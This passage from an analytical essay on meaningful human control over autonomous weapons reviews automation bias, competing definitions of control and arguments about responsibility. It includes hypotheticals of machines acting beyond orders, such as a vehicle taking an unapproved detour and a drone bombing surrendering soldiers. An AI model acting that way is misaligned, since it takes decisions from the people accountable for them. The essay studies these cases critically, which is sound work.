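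People do sometimes use context to catch a machine's error. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he already believed that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He also had a separate source, ground radar, which showed no missiles.

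Ramos's story also supports the other side. In August 2009, about 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Although Ramos had several sources, the snipers and gunners may have made the same mistake for the same reason, since people who expect to see the enemy tend to see them. Ramos concedes that software which compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped.

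On the Vincennes, such software could have warned that the crew were reporting a descent while the radar measured a climb. It wouldn't have needed to recognise airliners. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. Yet the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Flight 655 were all misidentified in the air, where clear skies make an aircraft easy to detect without making it easy to tell whose it is.

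### What has improved review

A common proposal is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study also answered before hearing from the robot, with as much time as they wanted, and still changed most of the answers it disputed. An independent first answer probably helps only if the reviewer has evidence to defend it with.

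Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. If explanations of how the software reached its answer are too simple or too demanding, they may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Training can help, but perhaps with only one kind of error. Around 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested people in a simulated cockpit with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Training on automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid hadn't reported. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as individuals did.

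The US Army's attempt to fix Patriot shows how hard this is in practice. It wrote new software and tried a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. In the 2006 test, according to Hawley, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. The test showed that better software doesn't make up for poor training, but it couldn't show what the new equipment would achieve with competent crews, because the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard.

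After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that commanders did not have to rely on spoken reports. The change is sensible and inexpensive, but his recommendation does not show that it would work.

The evidence on workload is mostly indirect, since none of these experiments compared reviewers who had many targets with reviewers who had few. But the number of flags limits how long a reviewer can spend on each one. At two minutes per flag, one reviewer needs almost ten hours for 293 flags. The stricter threshold in the earlier example produces only 100 flags, which take three hours and twenty minutes at that pace. Given the same total time, the reviewer could spend nearly three times as long on each flag.

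Armies could measure the effect of these changes by mixing pictures of known civilian vehicles into the flags that reviewers see and counting how many of those pictures the reviewers reject. They should include known military vehicles too, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

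## What meaningful human control requires

Many people want weapons to be used only with an effective human check, a condition usually called meaningful human control. Most participants in the debate on autonomous weapons accept this condition in some form, and their disagreement about what it means makes it easier to accept.

### Where the term came from

Article 36, a British non-profit, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate with a 2013 report on British policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* points to an earlier use in a 2001–02 publication on robotic warfare, but Article 36 turned the phrase into a demand. Its report listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator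 must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed stricter minimum standards. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that soldiers have rarely fought like this. Someone who fires a catapult, for example, has no perfect view of where the stone will land and can't call it back. This is a good objection to applying the standard to all weapons, but the ability to abort matters more for a drone that searches for a target for an hour after launch than for a stone,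 which can't search.

People agree more easily on what "meaningful" excludes than on what it requires. Suppose a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets and has very little control.

People also disagree about what the requirement is for. Some see it as a way to make sure that attacks comply with the existing law of war, in which case armies might need less human control as machines improve. Others see it as a separate principle and think a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if it always complied with the other rules.

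### What the operator must know and do

Horowitz and Scharre derive their definition from how armed forces already use weapons that few people object to. It has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

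Operators can have meaningful control without seeing the target. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but understands the missile and the situation well enough to judge whether to fire. Control also doesn't require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target can rely on the work of lawyers and planners, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

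Basing the definition on accepted practice keeps it realistic but makes that practice harder to criticise. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries own, among their examples of meaningful control. But they also cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real case of the accountability gap that such control should prevent. Their third component can reconcile these positions, because the Patriot crews had never learned that the software could misclassify aircraft. They therefore lacked control over a kind of weapon that a better-trained crew might have controlled.

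In their 2019 report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini give up on a single standard for every weapon. They want human control to do three things: stop malfunctions from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives and property. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

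| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets planned in advance, or in places such as deserts and the high seas if a person confirms that no civilians are there |
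| L4 | A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can abort | For defending occupied sites and vehicles, for instance against incoming missiles |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on the exceptions to the default. If a weapon loiters, learns its behaviour from data or operates in a swarm, that is a reason for a higher level of human control.

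Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch government view that commanders can exercise control when they plan the attack. They accept that this may work for a fixed target that planners know about in advance. It works much less well for a loitering weapon that looks for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time the weapon finds one.

This argument is strong when applied to a road with civilian traffic, but the complete ban on L5 would also seem to rule out the Harpy, which attacks enemy radars by itself, even over a stretch of sea with only warships on it. The levels are also a poor measure of the quality of a decision. An officer who picks five names from a list of 50 works at L2, and one who approves five names works at L3, but the first may know no more about these people than the second. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this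 separately by requiring that operators can understand the information the weapon uses and get an explanation for its suggestions. They concede that much of the machine learning of 2019 could not meet this requirement.

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose a simpler rule, under which people make all moral decisions and machines only carry them out. People must also have the time, information and awareness of the situation to decide properly, so a rushed approval isn't enough.

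They want to leave movement to the machine, but they define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy, freedom and safety. By that definition, choosing a low route over a village is a moral decision, because it affects people's privacy and perhaps their safety. A narrower rule that people decide whom and what to attack, and how much harm to bystanders to accept, would avoid this problem and keep most of the benefit.

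### Whose reasons the weapon follows

These definitions all start from what a person does at some stage of the attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophy of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people control an action if the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. A severe phobia of open spaces can make someone's behaviour unresponsive to reasons. They may see a person in the street who needs help, know that helping is right and still be unable to go outside.

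Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. They use a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the commander has a reason not to attack when children are present. The system must then meet two requirements:

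- If children were present, it would detect them, and the attack would not go ahead.
- If no children were present, it would not report any.

One attack that happened to spare some children doesn't show that the system meets the test, because it may have relied on a proxy that would fail in other cases. For example, one program told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

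The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped to design or use the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver can't control the car properly when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, if an operator gets control of a drone two seconds before impact, responsibility may trace back to whoever designed the handover.

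Meaningful human control therefore does not always require an operator, and an operator's presence does not guarantee it. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer, a commander or a legislator. A ship's gun that reliably holds fire when an airliner appears could be under meaningful human control even if nobody operates it during the engagement.

Under the tracking condition, people still have to choose an acceptable error rate, such as whether wrongly flagging 2% of civilian vehicles is good enough. No classifier passes Nozick's test every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reliability threshold, but they don't propose one. For a classifier of armoured carriers, the condition amounts to a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate, even in snow, in heavy traffic and against decoys.

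### Deciding in advance

Jamming or speed can keep operators out of the last part of an attack, so some authors want to secure control beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives that patients sign to set out which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would sign the directive before sending out a system that nobody can supervise. It would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, who is responsible for what, and what records the system must keep.

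Commanders would prepare by working through the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down events too fast to follow, such as a response to a cyberattack, and speed up those too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as an underwater drone's long surveillance voyage. They would need to know when the system stops by itself, how to reason with probabilities, and the limits of a classifier's confidence score.

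The medical comparison is imperfect because patients decide about their own bodies and bear the risk of misjudging the future, whereas commanders decide about people on a road who have agreed to nothing. The directive also can't list everything that might happen there. Still, it would give investigators a record of what the commander expected to compare with what the weapon did. Devitt argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

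Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same term for a looser arrangement. They build on mission command, a military tradition in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and let subordinates work out how. They think "control" conflicts with the purpose of autonomy and often depends on a radio link that the enemy will attack.

Their worked example is fictional and involves an evacuation, not an attack. An unmanned ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and orders it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall intent was to save the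 soldier's life. The commander later approves the detour.

A sensible human driver would do the same. But an armed drone with this freedom might leave its assigned wood to follow a howitzer into a village, because the commander's overall aim was to destroy the howitzer. A commander needs some limits on weapons that still hold if the radio link fails, and Devitt's written directive suits this better than a statement of intent.

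Hepworth and colleagues also argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to a system's deployment. People do always make those decisions, but each of them may have relied on someone else to ask how the weapon treats ambulances.

### Helping the operator decide

If the radio link does work, better tools might improve decisions during the mission. Several researchers, including two members of van Diggelen's team, have explored possible designs on paper. They chose an unarmed drone to avoid the polarised argument over lethal weapons, though a reconnaissance drone's footage can lead to an attack. In their fictional scenario, two soldiers on a peace mission use the drone to watch an area. The drone plans its own route and flies home if someone jams it. A decision-support system on a tablet combines its pictures with other data. The operator judges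 whether the people in view are combatants, and the team leader makes the decisions.

The researchers then asked how four ethical traditions would shape the drone and the tablet.

A drone with a utilitarian design compares outcomes by giving each option a score of 5*t* + 3*p* + *r*, where *t* is the troops' safety, *p* is the attitude of local people and *r* is the drone's chance of getting home. In the paper's example, flying high scores 5 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 2 = 12. Flying low upsets the villagers and scores 5 × 2 − 3 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the drone flies high. For an object that the drone can't classify, the operator's tablet shows the expected benefits and risks as coloured bars, and the operator can change how large an area and how long a period the estimate covers.

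This example is easier than most real choices, because flying high is at least as good on all three counts and would win with any positive weights. Suppose flying low made the troops safer, raising *t* to 4 and the score for flying low to 15. The drone would then fly low. But if the weight on local attitudes were 5 instead of 3, flying low would score only 11 and the drone would stay high. So whoever sets the weights makes a moral decision, perhaps months before the flight.

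A deontological design is based on duties and rights, so the drone follows fixed rules, such as staying out of a certain area. The operator's tablet shows which legal protections might apply and lets the operator consult a superior, which leaves a record for later investigation. If two duties conflict, the soldiers still have to decide which comes first.

Relational ethics focuses on how particular people depend on one another. The drone might fly around a religious building instead of over it, as a sign of respect. The tablet might show the name and face of a hospital's manager, with a note that people also get food and water there.

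Virtue ethics is about developing good character through practice, so it mostly concerns the soldiers. The tablet could remind the operator of virtues such as courage or compassion and of how an admired officer handled a similar case. The soldiers could then discuss their decisions in a debriefing.

The researchers recommend combining all four, but they only illustrated the tablet screens and did not build or test them, so we don't know whether any of the designs would lead soldiers to make better decisions. They also leave open whether soldiers could keep four perspectives in mind during an operation. Because the drone is unarmed, the study provides little evidence about whether such a tablet would prevent a wrongful attack.

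The evidence on human review suggests that giving the operator extra facts would help most. If a separate database shows that a building supplies a district with water, the operator has a reason to doubt the label "barracks". A reminder to be compassionate does little if the operator firmly believes the building is a barracks.

Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers the harder case of armed drones that accompany a crewed fighter into combat. Frank Kendall, as US Air Force secretary, envisaged up to five drones for each jet. Enemark sees one advantage over drones controlled from another continent, which is that signals over a short distance are harder to jam and arrive slightly sooner. That could leave enough time to divert a missile from a civilian who has just walked into the target area.

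But the pilot also has to fly and survive. Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if the pilot has time to check the AI's output and override it. If the drones quickly present a list of targets, a busy pilot may not notice that one target is a civilian aircraft. Pilots who get more data than they can process may also trust the AI because they feel they have no choice, which Enemark doesn't count as real trust.

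Some armed forces are interested in making pilots faster with devices that connect the brain directly to a computer. Enemark opposes these devices for two reasons. First, a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to direct drones, so the enemy might refuse to treat the pilot as hors de combat and might come to suspect every captured pilot. Second, a pilot who receives the AI's output directly in the brain might stop experiencing it as something to accept or reject.

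Both risks are speculative because Enemark's scenario is hypothetical, but his argument about time already applies to a pilot with an ordinary screen. If pilots must control the drones without implants, air forces may have to limit how many drones each pilot supervises or how fast the drones attack. They will be reluctant to do this if they expect the enemy not to do the same.

### Three test cases

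It is easier to see how the definitions differ if we apply them to particular attacks.

- Approval without evidence: an operator sees a cropped picture with the label "armoured carrier", has nothing to check it against, and approves the attack.
- Search in a bounded area: a commander sends a drone to attack armoured carriers on one stretch of road during the next forty minutes, and nobody can call it back.
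- A bad category: an armed force classifies anyone who gives fighters lodging as a fighter. An operator watches a guesthouse for hours, correctly establishes that fighters slept there, waits until the owner is alone and kills him.

None of the authors discusses these exact cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Is there meaningful human control? | Approval without evidence | Search in a bounded area | A bad category |
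| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | Yes, if the commander knows enough about the road | Doubtful, because someone got the law wrong |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly, through other people | Only if the drone would spare ambulances and people who surrender | Depends on whose reasons count |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, even if the level is acceptable | No | Acceptable level, but the safeguard fails |
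| Van Diggelen and colleagues | No | Unclear | Probably yes |
| Devitt | Depends on earlier preparation | Yes, if a sound directive covers it | No, if the directive ignored the law |

The operator who approves the picture has hardly more control than the person with the light bulb. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still find control here if the classifier reliably spares buses and ambulances and a commander who understands it chose to use it, because the attack then follows human reasons. The operator's approval adds nothing to that control. The danger is that an army will present the approval as its safeguard and never ask whether anyone else has control.

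The accounts differ most on the drone on the road. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, it is at L5 and therefore unacceptable. For Horowitz and Scharre, much depends on the traffic. A commander might have enough information to ensure a lawful attack on a road that civilians can't reach, but no commander could on the road behind the front, where two thirds of the classifier's flags were wrong. The tracking condition is stricter, because even on a road without civilians the drone would have to recognise a crew climbing out with their hands up. It seems the better test of control, since a commander who wants to spare people who surrender can't make this drone do so.

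In the guesthouse case, the operator is careful and gets every fact right, but lodging fighters doesn't make the owner a lawful target. Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on other people's decisions, so whoever wrote the category would be responsible for that part of the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals.

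Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, from more distant ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and fail to follow the distant ones. If the commanders wanted to attack only lawful targets and a lawyer made a mistake, the strike followed the instruction to kill this man but not their broader aim. If the leaders wanted to kill people who house fighters, the strike followed both the instruction and their broader aim.

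*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports the view that a system must follow good reasons, not just whatever reasons move the person in charge. On that view, neither version of the guesthouse strike would be under meaningful human control. A drawback is that we could no longer say that leaders who ordered an atrocity were in full control of it. It seems clearer to say that they had control and used it to commit a crime.

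### Control over the category

The operator in the guesthouse case was not careless, so better control at the moment of attack would not have saved the owner. Preventing that death required someone to be able to correct the targeting category. Correction was also needed at Minab. The officer who approved the strike could have cancelled it, but only changing the record would have stopped the next planner from making the same mistake.

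Control over a targeting category requires at least one person who approves the definition, knows how the labellers treated armoured carriers marked with a red cross, hears about errors in the field and can withdraw the category. It doesn't require every labeller to answer for every attack, since a contractor who draws boxes around carriers in thousands of pictures can't foresee a particular strike. Having such a person addresses the objection that control over categories spreads responsibility too thinly. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of this "problem of many hands", where it is hard to hold any one person responsible.

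Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. They think users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. If a drone hits an ambulance, responsibility can trace back to a commander who never asked how it treats ambulances. It can also trace back to the developer, if the developer assured the commander that the drone would spare ambulances but had never tested this.

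Control over categories also has a larger effect than a veto. An operator who notices a red cross and vetoes the strike saves one ambulance, but if developers can train the software to tell ambulances from other carriers, they may save ambulances on every flight. The people who define the categories can't know in advance who will be on the road or whether a crew has just surrendered, so an operator still needs to check the target before a strike.

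### Judgement shaped by the system

Some critics doubt that human judgement is independent of the system it is supposed to control. Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber argue that the system already shapes the agency of the people who work in it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz similarly argues that people who work with AI targeting systems come to see the world in the systems' terms, as objects to classify and process quickly, which leaves less room for moral doubt. Enemark cites work by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts on existing weapon systems so fast that their operators feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

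A serious problem for the tracking condition is that a system can change the human reasons it is meant to follow. An officer who has spent weeks approving names in 20 seconds each may come to believe that 20 seconds is enough. The system then follows his reasons very well, partly because it has changed them. Horowitz and Scharre's approach has a similar weakness, since a practice may be widely accepted only because people have got used to their machines.

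A targeting system shapes the judgement of the people who work in it, but their judgement can still be better or worse. Training, rank and fear shaped soldiers' judgement long before software did. The military lawyer in Kandahar and the Predator crew worked inside the same targeting system and looked at much the same evidence, but the lawyer judged it much better. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did. These differences would be hard to explain if the system determined everyone's judgement.

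The critics give a good reason not to rely on operators' own sense of being in control. Regular tests that mix known civilian vehicles in with those the system flags as possible targets are a better guide, provided that people outside the unit set the standard. If operators reject fewer of the civilian vehicles each month, working with the system is making their judgement worse, even if they feel as much in control as before.

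## The ethics of letting machines apply categories to people

Regular tests can show whether an operator can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. Similar tests might one day show that software distinguishes civilians from fighters better than operators do. Would it then be acceptable to let a drone classify a particular man as a fighter and kill him? Some objections to autonomous weapons disappear if the software is accurate enough, but others have little to do with accuracy.

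### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), makes the best-known argument for autonomy:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war because they are afraid, angry or want revenge.
2. A machine has no such feelings and needn't protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
3. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and do it faster.
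4. Machines could therefore come to break the law less often than soldiers do, which would save civilians.

Arkin adds that machines need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, the bias that investigators suspected in the Vincennes shootdown. He expects machines to be better than people, though not perfect.

His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 US Army surgeon general's survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This is good evidence for the first premise, but the survey measured attitudes and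 mostly lesser abuses, not unlawful killings, and it can't show that machines would do better.

Anger also doesn't explain many of the worst errors. A machine incapable of anger would have hit the school in Minab if it had relied on the same record. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan case was in Nevada, in no danger, and still looked for reasons to attack.

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pointed out that machines lack mercy as well as anger. He accepted that robots would not rape, and would not torture anyone unless programmed to, but soldiers sometimes show compassion beyond what the law requires. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine dehumanises both the people who use the weapons and their targets, and so erodes moral restraint. An army that plans a massacre would find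 an obedient machine more useful than a soldier who might refuse, so Arkin's argument is about armies that want to obey the law.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, replies that if software is better than soldiers at recognising civilians, it can advise soldiers, who would still make the decision. This is a good answer when the soldier reviewing the advice has time, a working radio link and some information the software lacks. Otherwise the review may add errors, because people reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

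To support Arkin's claim, researchers would have to put trained soldiers and a machine through the same staged encounters and count the wrongful attacks by each. The encounters would include actors who surrender, pretend to surrender, lie wounded or carry tools. No such comparison seems to be public. Arkin lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved "daunting problems", and writes in The World (2013) that he intends such systems for total war, not for places with many civilians.

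### Sparing one's own soldiers

Another argument for unmanned weapons concerns the people who would otherwise do the fighting. The philosopher Bradley Strawser set it out in 2010, and the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains how it bears on autonomy:

1. A state should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk unnecessarily.
2. In a just war, drones can achieve some legitimate goals as well as soldiers can, with less risk to the soldiers.
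3. The state should therefore use drones for these goals.

Strawser thinks drones are no different in principle from earlier weapons that moved soldiers farther from their enemies (1000-Word Philosophy, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

His argument was about remotely piloted drones, and it supports autonomy only if removing the operator spares further lives. An operator in Nevada is already safe, but removing operators in Ukraine might save lives, because they work near the front and their radio signals can reveal where they are. Armies would need to compare operator casualties and civilian deaths for both kinds of drone. If autonomous drones saved ten operators and killed ten more villagers, the principle would not justify them, because it doesn't allow a state to shift its soldiers' risk onto bystanders. Strawser, with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, later argued against autonomous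 weapons. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, they held that moral reasoning can't be reduced to rules and that machines can't act for the right reasons.

McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, explains that leaders in democracies like remote weapons because their citizens don't want to die, or lose their children, for aims that may not be worth it. Heyns argues similarly that if the public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative to drones may be no attack at all. This is a serious worry about unnecessary wars, but it applies almost as much to remotely piloted drones as to autonomous weapons, so it doesn't help much in deciding who or what should choose the target.

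### What a classification may miss

Soldiers may not attack anyone who is hors de combat. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, doubts that machines will soon be able to follow this rule, even if they can tell soldiers from civilians:

1. It is wrong to attack someone who has surrendered.
2. The signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention.
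3. Machines are likely to find this very difficult for years or decades.
4. Until they can do it reliably, it may be wrong to use them where people might surrender.

Sparrow finds three intentions in a genuine surrender. The soldier means to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so clear that missing it would be unreasonable. Someone who fakes surrender only pretends that he means to stop. If a drone spares everyone who raises their hands, troops can raise them until it leaves and then go on fighting, but if it ignores raised hands, it kills people who have surrendered.

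DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion. A small drone might recognise the attempt, but it can't take anyone prisoner. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrendered to a drone might be entitled to take up their weapons again after a reasonable time if no troops are close enough to collect them. Their enemies could then come to see every surrender to a drone as a trick.

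Asaro makes a similar argument about civilians, objecting that distinction is not a "sorting rule". Under ICRC guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if the act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly and is designed to support one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots a soldier to help the enemy meets all three conditions. He does not meet them if he shoots to stop the soldier from raping his daughter, because he is defending someone against unlawful violence. A camera that recorded only the shot would show the same thing in both cases.

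The best reply to the objection that machines can't see intentions is that soldiers can't either. They infer them from posture, timing and what happened before. If these signs are good enough for a soldier, they may be good enough for software, which might classify a surrender correctly without understanding what surrender is. Sparrow accepts that nothing in principle prevents this. Asaro's doubts date from 2012, and software has since become much better at interpreting language and pictures. But a cheap drone may carry a far simpler program than the best available, and a drone that is already diving has no time to do what a soldier can, which is shout an order and see whether the person obeys.

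Sparrow considers three standards for how reliably software must recognize surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they took all reasonable care, and almost perfectly. Suppose soldiers shoot 10 of every 100 people who try to surrender to them, and would shoot 4 if they were careful. A drone that shoots 6 meets only the lowest standard. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should still welcome it, but someone who thinks we owe each surrendering person reasonable care should not accept it just because soldiers are careless. Reasonable care seems the right aim, since an army choosing a weapon has more time to think than a soldier under fire. But if the only alternative is a platoon that shoots 10, rejecting the drone for missing that standard would lead to more deaths.

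The time between launch and impact matters too. Sparrow thinks it can be acceptable to use a weapon that can't recognise surrender if it hits soon after launch, because its target has little opportunity to surrender in that time. The problem is much greater for a drone that circles for an hour.

### Who is responsible

A drone might recognise surrender and attack anyway. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines one that knowingly bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. He then asks whom we should try for the war crime:

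1. A war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned users of the risk, or if the machine has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order did not determine what the machine did.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
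5. It is therefore wrong to send such machines to war.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing in war. In his view, we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why.

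Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume, because it concerns machines that act for reasons of their own and revise their goals from experience. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, for which the commander remains responsible. A Harpy, or a drone that searches a road for trucks, is much closer to artillery than to the machine he imagines. His worry may fit planning software better. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses battlefield software that sets goals and plans actions by itself, and whose parts may interact in ways that nobody programmed. Human approval may not close the responsibility gap there because, as Sparrow points out, a pilot who approves a target may rely entirely on a machine's identification of it.

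Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use this comparison against him. They argue that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, who abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, and that person's partial competence doesn't excuse the giver. This reply is convincing. A commander who releases a drone that might massacre prisoners is responsible for taking that risk, even without choosing the massacre.

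Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, in which nobody is to blame for a death. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Some drugs harm a few patients even when everyone involved has done their job. A weapon could likewise kill the wrong person even if its developers, regulators and users were all careful. Simpson and Müller think it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and conclude that governments must regulate its design. But a farmer near the front, unlike someone crossing a bridge, may get no benefit from the weapon, and an army that doesn't answer to him, rather than his own government, sets its acceptable error rate.

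Others try to assign responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides it along the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Because that person has volunteered, the proposal avoids Sparrow's objection that blaming the commander is unfair. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. Heyns notes that commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew, or should have known, what was planned. He suggests recording every lethal attack, reviewing all the footage and relying more on state responsibility. A state can pay compensation without anyone proving what a particular officer knew, though this may do less to deter the officer.

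In a debate with Forge, Galliott rejects the responsibility gap as a reason for a ban. He seems right about present weapons, since some accounts already make tracing responsibility to a person a condition of control. To show that autonomy widens the gap in practice, critics would need evidence that investigators identify a responsible person less often after autonomous strikes than after others. The record for other strikes may also be poor, as the Pentagon's delay over its Minab report suggests.

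### Killing without considering the person

Asaro would object even to an accurate machine whose commander accepted full responsibility:

1. Killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that case.
2. People can pass this duty to another person, who can be responsible for it, but not to a machine.
3. A killing that a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary, however few mistakes the machine makes.

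He compares this to a court. A program might reach correct verdicts more often than judges, but the defendant would lose the chance to persuade a person that the rule doesn't fit the case. The comparison is weak for war, because a soldier asleep in a trench has no chance to persuade the artillery crew that shells him either.

Heyns argues that someone has to make the decision to kill and bear the weight of each life lost, including those of enemy fighters. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said when he presented his report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points and that machines can't understand the value of a life.

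Opponents answer that accepted weapons don't involve considering the individual either. An artillery crew may know nothing about the men in the trench they are shelling. Using a drone that checks whether each man is armed arguably takes more account of him than shelling does. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

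Asaro and Heyns could reply that a person at least decided to attack the men in that trench, whereas nobody decided to attack the particular men whom a drone finds in a wood. This difference is real, but it depends on how widely the drone searches, and it disappears if the commander sends the drone to attack everyone in a single trench. Heyns also says that states banned landmines partly because they kill without human deliberation. But the 1997 treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, so its members may still lay anti-vehicle mines, which kill drivers without human deliberation.

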